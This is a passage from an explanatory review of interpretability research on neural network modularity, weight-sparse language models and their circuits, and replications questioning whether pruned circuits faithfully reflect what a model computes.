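Pruning made the plain MLP more modular, and in all five training runs the network had a lower n-cut than every shuffled version of it. But pruning lowered the n-cut of the shuffled networks almost as much, so most of the improvement came from sparsity alone. After pruning, about 74% of an average cluster's connection strength still went to other clusters.

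Pruning didn't have the same benefit for the small convolutional networks. Their n-cut fell slightly, but they were less modular than random arrangements of the same weights. After pruning, a larger convolutional network trained on small colour photographs was more modular than shuffled versions of itself if its training had included dropout, but not if it had used neither dropout nor another penalty. All six ImageNet classifiers that Filan and colleagues tested were more modular than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions, even though the researchers hadn't pruned them.

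The L1 result supports Liu and colleagues' reason for adding a length penalty. The pruned L1 network was sparse but much less modular than versions of it with shuffled weights. The gap may be overstated, because shuffling a very sparse network can cut off small groups of neurons, which artificially lowers the n-cut.

### Modular wiring and modular function

Filan and colleagues' measure uses only the weights, so it describes structural modularity (in the wiring) but not functional modularity (in what the parts do). *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* treats these as separate properties, and either can occur without the other. Liu and colleagues' addition network had three visibly separate modules, but removing any one cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. They compare the modules to voters, though if one of three reliable voters were removed,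 the other two would usually still be right. Conversely, two strong weights can connect one part of a network to another and always cancel out, so that the graph shows a strong link where there is no influence.

Filan and colleagues looked for a connection between wiring and function by training MLPs on a mixture of two tasks, recognising digits and counting vertical lines. If different regions specialised in different kinds of image, these networks should have been more modular than networks trained on either task alone, but their n-cuts fell between those of the single-task networks. Another test gave some support to the idea that modules reflect separate computations. MLPs that had to add the classes of two different images side by side were more consistently modular relative to their shuffled versions than MLPs shown two images of the same class, although their n-cuts weren't consistently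 lower.

Researchers can also encourage modular wiring without specifying subtasks. Filan and colleagues assigned neurons to ten random groups before training and weakened the starting weights between groups. After training and pruning on MNIST, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffled networks, with no loss of accuracy. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters imposed in this way make a network easier to interpret. They divided the neurons of a layer into four arbitrary groups of equal size and rewarded the network during training for keeping its weights within them. The reward was proportional to

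$$C = \frac{\text{sum of squared weights within clusters}}{\text{sum of all squared weights}},$$

which is about 0.25 for random weights and 1 for clusters with no connections between them.

Circuit pruning identified the circuit behind each class in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The circuits had 61.25% more parameters on average in the ordinary network than in the clustered one, so clustering made them roughly 38% smaller. The penalty targeted only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters. Removing all of these would shrink the network by less than 0.4%, so the smaller circuits must reflect a wider reorganisation.

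The clusters did not specialise more than arbitrary groups of neurons in an ordinary network. Golechha and colleagues switched clusters on and off to test whether each was sufficient or necessary for recognising a class. One cluster was sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, but groups in the ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. In Gemma, a language model they trained on chemistry questions, neither the clustered nor the ordinary version had groups that specialised in types of question, and the clustered version performed worse.

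GPT-2 was a partial exception. Golechha and colleagues tested the four clusters in a layer by keeping only one active at a time. Most of the predictions that the clustered model could still make worked with only one or two of the clusters, whereas in the ordinary model three or four groups could often make the same prediction. The clusters were less interchangeable, but this doesn't identify a distinct job for any of them. Golechha and colleagues conclude that clustering did not make the model easier to interpret in the ways they had expected, and suggest that they may have looked for specialisation at the wrong level of detail. Another possible reason is that their measure applies to one weight matrix at a time, so information can still mix between clusters in other layers.

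An alternative is to look for modules by function from the start. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (*Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, 2022) grouped units either by how they respond to inputs or by how they affect outputs. Methods of the same kind usually produced similar groups, but there was little similarity between the groups produced by the two kinds. Units that respond similarly to inputs may therefore affect outputs differently, so groups that help someone understand what a network detects may not help them understand how it uses that information.

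## Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

The penalties described so far push weights towards zero but don't set how many reach it. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set that number directly, in language models instead of small classifiers. Their study, published in November 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is the strongest evidence so far that one kind of simplicity, having few nonzero weights, produces circuits people can understand.

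### Zeroing weights after every step

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. They learned to predict the next token in Python programs that larger OpenAI models had written. The researchers took 10 billion of the dataset's 35 billion tokens from especially simple and repetitive code, hoping this would make interesting circuits easier to see in small models.

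Training begins with a dense model. After each small update to the weights (an optimiser step), the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps the same fraction in every matrix and usually lowers that fraction steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero.

The optimiser still calculates an update for every weight, so a weight at zero becomes nonzero again if its update makes it larger than one of the weights currently kept. By contrast, the pruning that Frankle and Bau used on ResNet-50 removes weights permanently. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth penalty that approximates the number of nonzero weights, but it gave slightly higher losses at every level of sparsity.

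The limit on nonzero weights covers biases and the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. The researchers made one exception, a dense table with a number for every pair of tokens, which captures how likely the second is to follow the first. The table is easy to understand, and it means the model doesn't have to use its few nonzero weights to memorise common pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the number of nonzero weights in some of the models.

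The models also have mildly sparse activations. All but the largest quarter of activations are set to zero wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, writes to it or computes something in between. Gao and colleagues found that adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity helped, but that too much worsened the tradeoff between performance and circuit size.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

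To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a program. In one, it has to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. In another, it has to decide whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines what code can follow.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron or channel, and each edge is a nonzero weight. A residual channel counts as a separate node each time a layer reads from it or writes to it.

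The search learns a number $\tau_i$ for each node, which switches the node on or off for all prompts and all tokens:

$$x_i \;\to\; m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\mu_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's activation and $\mu_i$ is its average over the training data, so switching a node off replaces its activation with that average (mean ablation). The search minimises the task loss plus a small penalty for each node that stays on.

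Gradient descent can't normally learn an on/off switch. If $\tau_i$ moves from 0.3 to 0.2, the node stays on and the loss doesn't change, so the gradient is zero. Gao and colleagues therefore ran the model with the real switch but calculated the gradient as if the switch were a smooth S-shaped curve. This surrogate gradient is approximate, but searching with it produced much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest estimated importance.

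After the search, the researchers adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit just reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. Guessing between two answers would give a loss of 0.69. They also rescaled the circuit's outputs to correct its confidence, and tuned the search with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

A common alternative to mean ablation replaces a node's activation with its activation on a paired prompt. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that this made good scores easier to reach, but the resulting circuits lacked important parts. For example, both prompts in a pair might use the same variable name. Swapping activations then leaves the name intact, so the search can leave out the nodes that copy it, even though the model needs them.

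### Circuits sixteen times smaller

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, meaning that they predicted Python code equally well. The sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges at any given task loss. This figure uses the geometric mean over tasks, which keeps one huge circuit from dominating the result. (Two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100, but an ordinary mean of 505.)

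They also tested whether the circuits were necessary by ablating only each circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the model running. The model's performance on the task collapsed, which rules out a second, equally good way to do the task elsewhere in the model. This doesn't guarantee that the circuit works the same way inside the full model, and Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found cases in which it doesn't.

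Part of the 16-fold difference comes from counting edges, because a dense model has more edges between any two groups of neurons. To see whether people could also understand the circuits, Gao and colleagues chose three because they looked simple and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each.

### How the model closes a string

The first circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses an attention head, which works by comparing tokens. The head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it can look at. It multiplies the query by each key, turns the products into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. The circuit closes a string in five steps:

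1. Two residual channels, 205 and 207, encode the opening token. One responds to a single quotation mark and the other to a double one.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP, 2790 and 863, each read one of these channels. One neuron detects double quotation marks and the other detects single ones.
3. Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 is positive for either mark, so it shows where a string opened. Channel 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it shows which kind of mark it was.
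4. Head 82 in layer 10 uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. Its query is a positive constant, so the last token attends to the place where channel 985 is high, which is the opening mark.
5. The head writes the value it finds there to channel 83, which makes the matching closing mark more likely.

Suppose the query times the key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The opening mark then gets $e^6/(e^6+20)$, or 95%, of the attention, and the head copies the mark's type almost unchanged.

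Of the nine edges, two lead into the neurons, four lead from the neurons to channels 985 and 460, two lead from those channels into the attention head, and one leads out of the head. The head's query is constant, so it needs no incoming weight.

The description simplifies the model slightly. Gao and colleagues checked it by fixing the query at a constant over all the training data, which raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query. A constant therefore reproduces most, but not all, of what the query does.

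The researchers also checked whether nodes had the same meaning outside the task. Channel 83 kept its meaning across ordinary Python code, where it was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They picked this example because it was unusually clean.

### How the model counts brackets

In the second task, the model has to close a list of numbers with one bracket if the list is flat, or two if it is a list of lists. Gao and colleagues found that the model does this by averaging.

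The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. Head 125 in layer 2 combines them into a single value that is high at every opening bracket. The head's query is almost zero, so it gives all tokens equal attention and its output is the average of this value over the text so far. With $b$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens, the output is proportional to

$$\frac{b}{n}.$$

The head writes this number to channel 1249, where it serves as an estimate of how deeply the list is nested.

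Head 80 in layer 4 turns the estimate into a yes-or-no decision. It uses the estimate as its query, and an attention sink, which is a learned constant, competes with the tokens for attention. When the estimate is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. When the estimate is high, the tokens get most of the attention and the head's output indicates that the list is nested, so the model writes two closing brackets.

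An average is an unreliable way to measure depth, and this lets us predict when the model will fail. Suppose the threshold for a nested list is 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (correct) |
| Short nested list | 3 | 12 | 0.25 | Two brackets (correct) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets (wrong) |
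| Long nested list | 3 | 60 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |

The numbers here are invented, but Gao and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in the real model. A code comment with an unmatched opening bracket made the model close a flat list with two brackets. Making nested lists longer lowered the activation of channel 1249 and, with it, the probability of the correct answer. This happened in both the full model and the isolated circuit.

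Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so people could learn about dense models by studying sparse ones. However, this doesn't prove that both kinds of model use the same mechanism, because dense models might fail on long lists for some other reason.

Correct predictions like these are better evidence of understanding than a small edge count, but the explanation needed more manual work than the first one. The researchers' simplified drawing has 7 nodes and 4 edges, and it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Some of these repeat what other parts do. For example, attention in layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, and its output closely follows what layer 2 has already written. The researchers removed the layer 3 output and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if the removed parts do something different,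 although they found little sign of that here.

### Finding a circuit without knowing the task

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. When the program creates the variable, one attention head copies its name to the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that token and copies the type from it. Gao and colleagues describe this explanation as partial.

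All three circuits came from tasks that the researchers had thought of in advance. To discover behaviour that nobody has thought of, someone would have to start from a node and follow its edges, which is easier when there are few of them. The researchers counted the edges that connect each circuit's main parts to the rest of the network:

| Circuit | Edges to the rest of the network | Could someone trace it without examples of the task? |
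|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Gao and colleagues are optimistic |
| Counting brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for parts the explanation leaves out | Probably difficult |
| Tracking a variable's type | 100 | Possibly difficult |

So even in a model with almost no connections, tracing a fairly simple behaviour from the weights alone may be hard.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For example, a rule might pick out words that introduce speech, such as "called" and "shouted".

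They then tested the rule on new text. With the weight switched off everywhere else, restoring it only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance. Restoring it only where the rule didn't apply had to recover no more than 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of all tokens, since a rule that covers everything would explain nothing. They tested each rule on ten separate pieces of text and counted only weights that passed reliably:

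| Model | Nonzero MLP weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| A sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest pair to compare because they share an architecture. The sparse model has fewer weights that someone can explain with a rule, but it also has far fewer unexplained nonzero weights. About 98% of its weights are zero, so at these rates, 10,000 of its weights would include about 200 nonzero ones, of which 19 have a rule and 181 don't. In the dense model, 150 of 10,000 weights would have a rule and 9,850 wouldn't.

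The difference arises partly because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one usually has little effect for a rule to describe. The sparse models had many more weights with a large effect, and about a quarter of those had a reliable rule. The test still supports the claim that weight sparsity helps, because it doesn't count edges and it checks predictions on new text. It also shows that most of the nonzero weights in these sparse models remain unexplained.

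### Wider models with fewer connections per neuron

When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and allowed fewer of them to be nonzero, circuits became smaller but the model predicted code less well.

Making the model wider eased this conflict. With the number of nonzero weights held constant, wider models had lower loss and smaller circuits. A matrix that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others and has 10,000 nonzero weights gives each neuron an average of 10 incoming connections. If both layers grow to 2,000 neurons and the number of nonzero weights stays at 10,000, the average falls to 5. There are also 4 million possible connections instead of 1 million, so training can find a better arrangement.

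The most readable models are therefore very large by other measures. Gao and colleagues' models had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, but between 7.4 million and 1.9 billion weights in total. Widening a model at a fixed L0 norm adds parameters and neurons. It also makes the weights slightly longer to describe, because specifying the position of each nonzero weight takes two more bits when there are four times as many positions. By all three measures, the models became more complex as their circuits shrank. This fits Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that a dense network simulates a much wider, sparser one.

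Training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger. The researchers also tested how well circuits worked when each node could take only two values, roughly "on" and "off". A feature with two values is easier to explain than one whose exact strength matters. Wider models tended to do better on this test and to have smaller circuits. At a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights usually did better on the test, although models with fewer tended to have smaller circuits. The data were noisy, but they suggest that extreme weight sparsity may make circuits smaller while making individual activations harder to summarise.

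### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Much of this difference arises because graphics processors work fastest on dense blocks of numbers, which scattered zeros break up. On the H100 chip, the units that multiply dense blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for its other units. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help somewhat, but they don't think models with scattered nonzero weights can ever be as efficient as dense ones.

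Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still listed this and the cost as open problems. Circuits for more complex tasks are also harder to interpret, because they spread some concepts over several nodes that also do other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might separate these concepts, or that a little superposition might be useful to a network.

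Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to train the most capable models this way. They hope instead to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and use it to learn what kinds of circuits to look for in other models. That is still a long way off. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even the existing small models remain uninterpreted.

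### Connecting sparse models to dense ones

Another option is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model with the same number of layers and linked them with "bridges". Before each attention block and each MLP, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates in the opposite direction.

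Even if a bridge translates activations accurately, the two models could compute the next layer's activations in different ways. The researchers therefore also ran mixed models, which use the early layers of one model, then a bridge, then the later layers of the other. They trained the sparse model and the bridges so that the mixed models' predictions would match the dense model's.

They tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense one. In the first test, they gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They then set the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to the value it would have if the string had begun with a single mark. When they carried this change over, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in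 a colon had a weaker effect.

The bridges can be used to find directions in the dense model that influence its answers, but these results don't yet show that the dense model computes those answers with the same circuit. The researchers tested only two tasks and chose the channels by hand, and they call the results preliminary.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix $W$ in a trained network by a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices, which avoids training a second model. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ connects to only a few inputs and a few outputs. In models with up to 27 billion parameters, circuits made of these units usually needed fewer edges than circuits from competing methods to reach the same sufficiency and necessity. But in the larger models, the researchers replaced only one matrix at a time,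 so their circuits cover a small part of the computation.

### Dense models may be less tangled than they seem

Sparse training is worthwhile only if dense models are very hard to read. Many researchers assume they are, so they build circuits from SAE features instead of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model.

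They looked for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They ranked nodes by their estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the values of the others with their averages. Then they measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also tried removing the circuit and keeping everything else.

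Earlier work had often measured an MLP's output after the MLP had combined its neurons and written the result to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this step, which made their circuits about 100 times smaller. They then switched to a more accurate way of estimating each neuron's influence. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference, and removing them destroyed almost all of it. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller.

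Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons work better than the MLP's outputs because each neuron has its own nonlinear function, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. The MLP's output has no such function, so a feature can point in any direction across the residual channels.

Their result may also explain part of the 16-fold gap found by Gao and colleagues, who included residual channels as circuit nodes in both dense and sparse models. If residual channels are a poor way to describe a dense model, including them will make its circuits look larger than counting only neurons would. Neither study tested this directly.

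People can also make sense of neurons. Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Weakening or strengthening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they weakened the Texas group, the model's answer was the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing just one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

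However, a circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues also pruned the edges between neurons in the agreement task, they needed about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference. Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing a string has nine edges, though the tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Dense training can therefore produce neurons that are individually meaningful, but following how they work together still means tracing far more connections than in a weight-sparse model.

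## Whether small circuits show what the model really computes

Gao and colleagues found their small circuits with a search that switches off as many nodes as it can while keeping the task loss low. The search does not reward circuits for using the same method as the full model. In February 2026, Drori published a replication that tested whether such circuits do use the same method.

### A replication on simple stories

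Drori trained four small transformers, each with two layers, on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of short stories in plain English. One model was dense, and in the other three between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero. The models had to complete three kinds of sentence:

| Task | Example | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a pronoun to a name | "when leo ran to the beach," | "he" |
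| Matching a pronoun to the first of two names | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | "him" |
| Ending a sentence | "why do you want that key" | "?" |

On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the third task, only two of them did, and by a smaller margin. Drori measured circuits by their nodes, which removes the advantage a sparse model automatically has when researchers count edges. But the models weren't closely matched, since the sparse ones had 0.5 million to 1.3 million nonzero weights and the dense one had 1.4 million.

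The replication also differed in how it switched nodes off. Gao and colleagues replaced a node's activation with its average, while Drori replaced it with zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits. A commenter on the post had generally found the opposite. Drori later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. Gao and colleagues' circuits may therefore have the problems that Drori found, but the replication doesn't show how often.

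### A circuit for a rule the model never learned

If a low task loss showed that a circuit was part of the model's computation, the search for a low-loss circuit should fail on a task the model can't do. Drori created such a task by changing the correct answers in the first pronoun task. The correct next token became "when" after a sentence about a woman, such as "when rita went to the woods,", and "is" after a sentence about a man.

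The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task correctly more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needs about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori found it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needs a larger circuit, but worrying that a small circuit could do it at all.

The search can succeed because it has so many circuits to choose from. In a model with 10,000 nodes, there are about $10^{87}$ ways to keep exactly 30. Choosing among that many combinations is a way of fitting the data, even though the weights never change. Drori cites earlier studies that used similar searches to find parts of randomly weighted networks that did well on vision tasks. These parts differ from Frankle and Carbin's lottery tickets, which reached high accuracy only after further training.

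### Attention patterns and nodes that change after pruning

Drori also compared the internals of the full and pruned models on the real tasks. In the full model, one attention head moves information about the name "rita" to the end of the sentence, where the last token attends much more strongly to "rita" than to the other words. The pruned model uses the same head but lacks the nodes that compute its queries and keys, so the head attends equally to every token.

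The pruned model still gets the pronoun right because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Suppose a value node outputs 6 at the name and 0 at the five other tokens. If the head attends equally to all six tokens, the average is 1, which still shows the name's gender. Someone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the head doesn't need to find the name, but finding it is an important part of what the full model does.

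Individual nodes can also change their meaning. One node in the circuit for sentences with two names has negative activations on female names in the pruned model. In the full model, it has positive activations on male names. A simple way this could happen is for the node to add up two inputs:

| | Female name | Male name |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | −2 | 0 |
| Input B | +2 | +2 |
| Node in the full model (A + B) | 0 | +2 |
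| Node after pruning removes B (A alone) | −2 | 0 |

Both versions distinguish male from female names, so this change is less serious than two others. In the pruned model, one node's activation at the end of the sentence depends on the gender of the first name and helps choose the pronoun, but in the full model its activation there doesn't depend on the first name at all. Another node separates questions from statements only after pruning. These nodes can't have the same role in the full model, because they don't carry the necessary information there.

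Looking at activations in the full model guards against this mistake. Gao and colleagues did this for the channel that records the type of quotation mark and found that the channel kept its meaning across ordinary code. Drori's own walkthroughs of the circuits use activations from the pruned models instead, and the explanations still looked sensible.

### Circuits that follow the wrong rule

A circuit can also match the model on every kind of prompt used in the search and differ on others. In the task with two names, Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the names had opposite genders. Two rules then always give the same answer:

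- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Choose the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's.

After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", both rules give "him". If the second name is Peter instead of Mia, the first rule still gives "him", but the second gives "her".

The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the two names had different genders and 0.81 when they had the same gender. It must have mostly used the first rule, because the second is always wrong when both names have the same gender.

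Drori ran the search 100 times on this model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits followed the second rule, since they gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, while others followed the first.

Including same-gender prompts in the search would have excluded the second rule. But this works only when researchers already know which alternative to exclude, and they usually search for a circuit because they don't know how the model does the task. Repeating the search can still reveal an error, because circuits that give different outputs on the same new prompts can't all match the model.

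### How normalisation turns a weak signal into a strong one

One reason that pruned models do so well with so few nodes may be layer normalisation, or LayerNorm. Before a transformer's layers read the residual stream, and again before the model produces its output, this operation rescales the stream to a standard size. Leaving out some details, it divides each of the stream's $d$ channels by their root mean square:

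$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}.$$

Removing nodes shrinks the stream, because fewer nodes write to it. The divisor shrinks too, so normalisation magnifies whatever is left. Suppose the stream has four channels, and the first one favours "she" over "he". The output layer multiplies this channel by 3 to get the difference between the two words' scores:

| Model | Stream before normalisation | Divisor | First channel afterwards | Probability of "she" |
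|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | (2, 4, 4, 8) | 5 | 0.4 | 77% |
| Pruned | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.25 | 1.6 | 99% |
| Pruned, with the full model's divisor | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) | 5 | 0.08 | 56% |

Pruning removed four-fifths of the evidence for "she", but the pruned model is more confident than the full one. The remaining nodes look decisive, although they supply only a small part of the evidence in the full model.

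The numbers in this example are invented, but Drori confirmed that the stream entering the final normalisation is smaller after pruning. To remove the effect, Drori ran the full model on each batch of text, saved its divisors and used them in the pruned model, as in the last row of the table. With the divisors frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Larger circuits weren't always more faithful, though. Freezing the divisors produced circuits that did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 residual channels but worse in the model with 1,024. This surprised Drori, who suggests that luck may have played a part. Drori tuned the search's settings once for each model and task and then used them for all 100 runs, so one unlucky choice could have affected every run. Freezing the divisors stops one kind of distortion, but the search can still find circuits that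 work differently from the model.

### What the replication implies for sparse training

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but that the results are little evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. A weight-sparse model could have small, faithful circuits that the algorithm fails to find.

However, the result that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller still depends on the search. If the search leaves out parts of the real computation in both kinds of model, the gap between faithful circuits could be larger or smaller than 16-fold. Drori therefore proposes to find a good measure of faithfulness, change the search to satisfy it, and check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

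It is hard to measure whether a small circuit shows what the model really computes. Drori ranked nodes by how much the task loss rose when each was removed, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no obvious meaning, and Drori suspects that they only keep activations in their normal range. If so, a circuit could leave them out and still explain how the model chooses its answer.

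Gao and colleagues used one circuit to predict correctly that long lists would cause errors. This evidence doesn't depend on the circuit's size, and a circuit that had little to do with the model's real method would be unlikely to yield a correct prediction. But it supports only that carefully studied circuit, not the unexamined ones on which the average is based.

### Removing nodes in the worst possible combination

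A commenter on Drori's post suggested another way for a search to go wrong. Suppose node A adds 3 to the score of the correct answer and node B subtracts 3. Removing only one would change the score by 3, but removing both changes nothing, so the search can treat both as irrelevant. In a large model, a search can look for sets of important nodes whose effects cancel out.

The commenter suggested removing random subsets of the unwanted nodes, or letting an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage, instead of removing them all together. If A and B are outside the circuit, the adversary can remove A and keep B, which exposes the problem. The commenter added that researchers would then no longer need to freeze the normalisation.

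Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a language model with 67 million parameters, which they had already split into simple parts by a method called parameter decomposition. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the parts responsible, once without an adversary and once with one, and then tested both circuits:

| Parts in the circuit | Remove all other parts | Remove others at random | Remove others adversarially |
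|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (search without an adversary) | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 (search with an adversary) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The entries are the probabilities of "her". The random test also allowed the parts to be only partly removed.

The six-part circuit is easy to read. One path carries the information that the princess is female, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The circuit also predicts "her" after "The lady lost", and it passes the random test. But it leaves out the parts that hold back competing predictions, so an adversary can make "her" almost impossible by choosing which of the other parts to keep. The six parts contribute to the answer, but the rest of the model matters too.

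In this example, a more faithful explanation needs 25 times as many parts. Even the larger circuit is incomplete, because the adversary still lowers the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. The researchers don't attempt to explain all 150 parts. The results for "The prince lost his crown" were similar. Bushnaq and colleagues think these findings cast some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks.

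An adversarial test can also be too strict. If the adversary can choose a different subset for each input, it can use random noise to break a faithful circuit. The commenter's group therefore makes it choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs. How strict the test should be is a matter of judgement, and a stricter test will usually make circuits larger.

### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim look for a short rule that describes where in ordinary text a single weight matters, rather than searching for a circuit. Removing one weight allows little of the cancellation and rescaling that affect large-scale pruning.

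Reliable rules were found for a far larger share of the nonzero weights in sparse models than in dense ones. The comparison used Drori's own sparse and dense story models, so the advantage of sparse training still appears in a test that doesn't use the disputed search.

The percentages depend on how strict the test is. Another version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), reports rules for 17–35% of nonzero weights in sparse models and 5–9% in dense ones. The stricter count of nonzero MLP weights, which requires a rule to hold reliably across ten text samples, gave 9.6–15% for sparse models and 0.4–1.5% for dense ones. Many of the dense models' apparent successes were due to a lucky choice of sample. In Pythia-70m, less than half of the variation in scores between weights remained after accounting for this luck, compared with 85–90% in the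 sparse models.

The rules must also be able to use the relevant information. One weight in Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit helps keep the model from closing a string too early. Rules based only on the current token could not describe this weight, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The best of them scored −0.98, well below the passing score of 0.75. When rules could also use the eight preceding tokens, the best one scored 0.83.

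This approach identifies when a weight matters but not what the weight computes or how it works with other weights. It can also miss redundancy. If two weights do the same job, removing either one may have no effect, even though removing both would. The approach therefore can't replace circuits as explanations of whole behaviours.

### One network, thousands of valid explanations

Better tests can eliminate false circuits, but several circuits might pass all of them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One of these networks computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

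There is more than one way to compute XOR from simpler operations. One method checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true:

$$(a \text{ OR } b) \text{ AND NOT } (a \text{ AND } b).$$

Another looks for either of the two cases in which only one input is true:

$$(a \text{ AND NOT } b) \text{ OR } (b \text{ AND NOT } a).$$

A network's activations may fit two different descriptions. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any positive output as "true", and AND if we count only 2 as "true". Whether either reading works depends on how we interpret later neurons.

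In a single small network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, which makes about 45,500 explanations of a very simple function. Larger networks had more valid explanations. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, presumably because an explanation then has to satisfy more conditions. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a network that recognises handwritten digits, so the problem isn't limited to logical functions.

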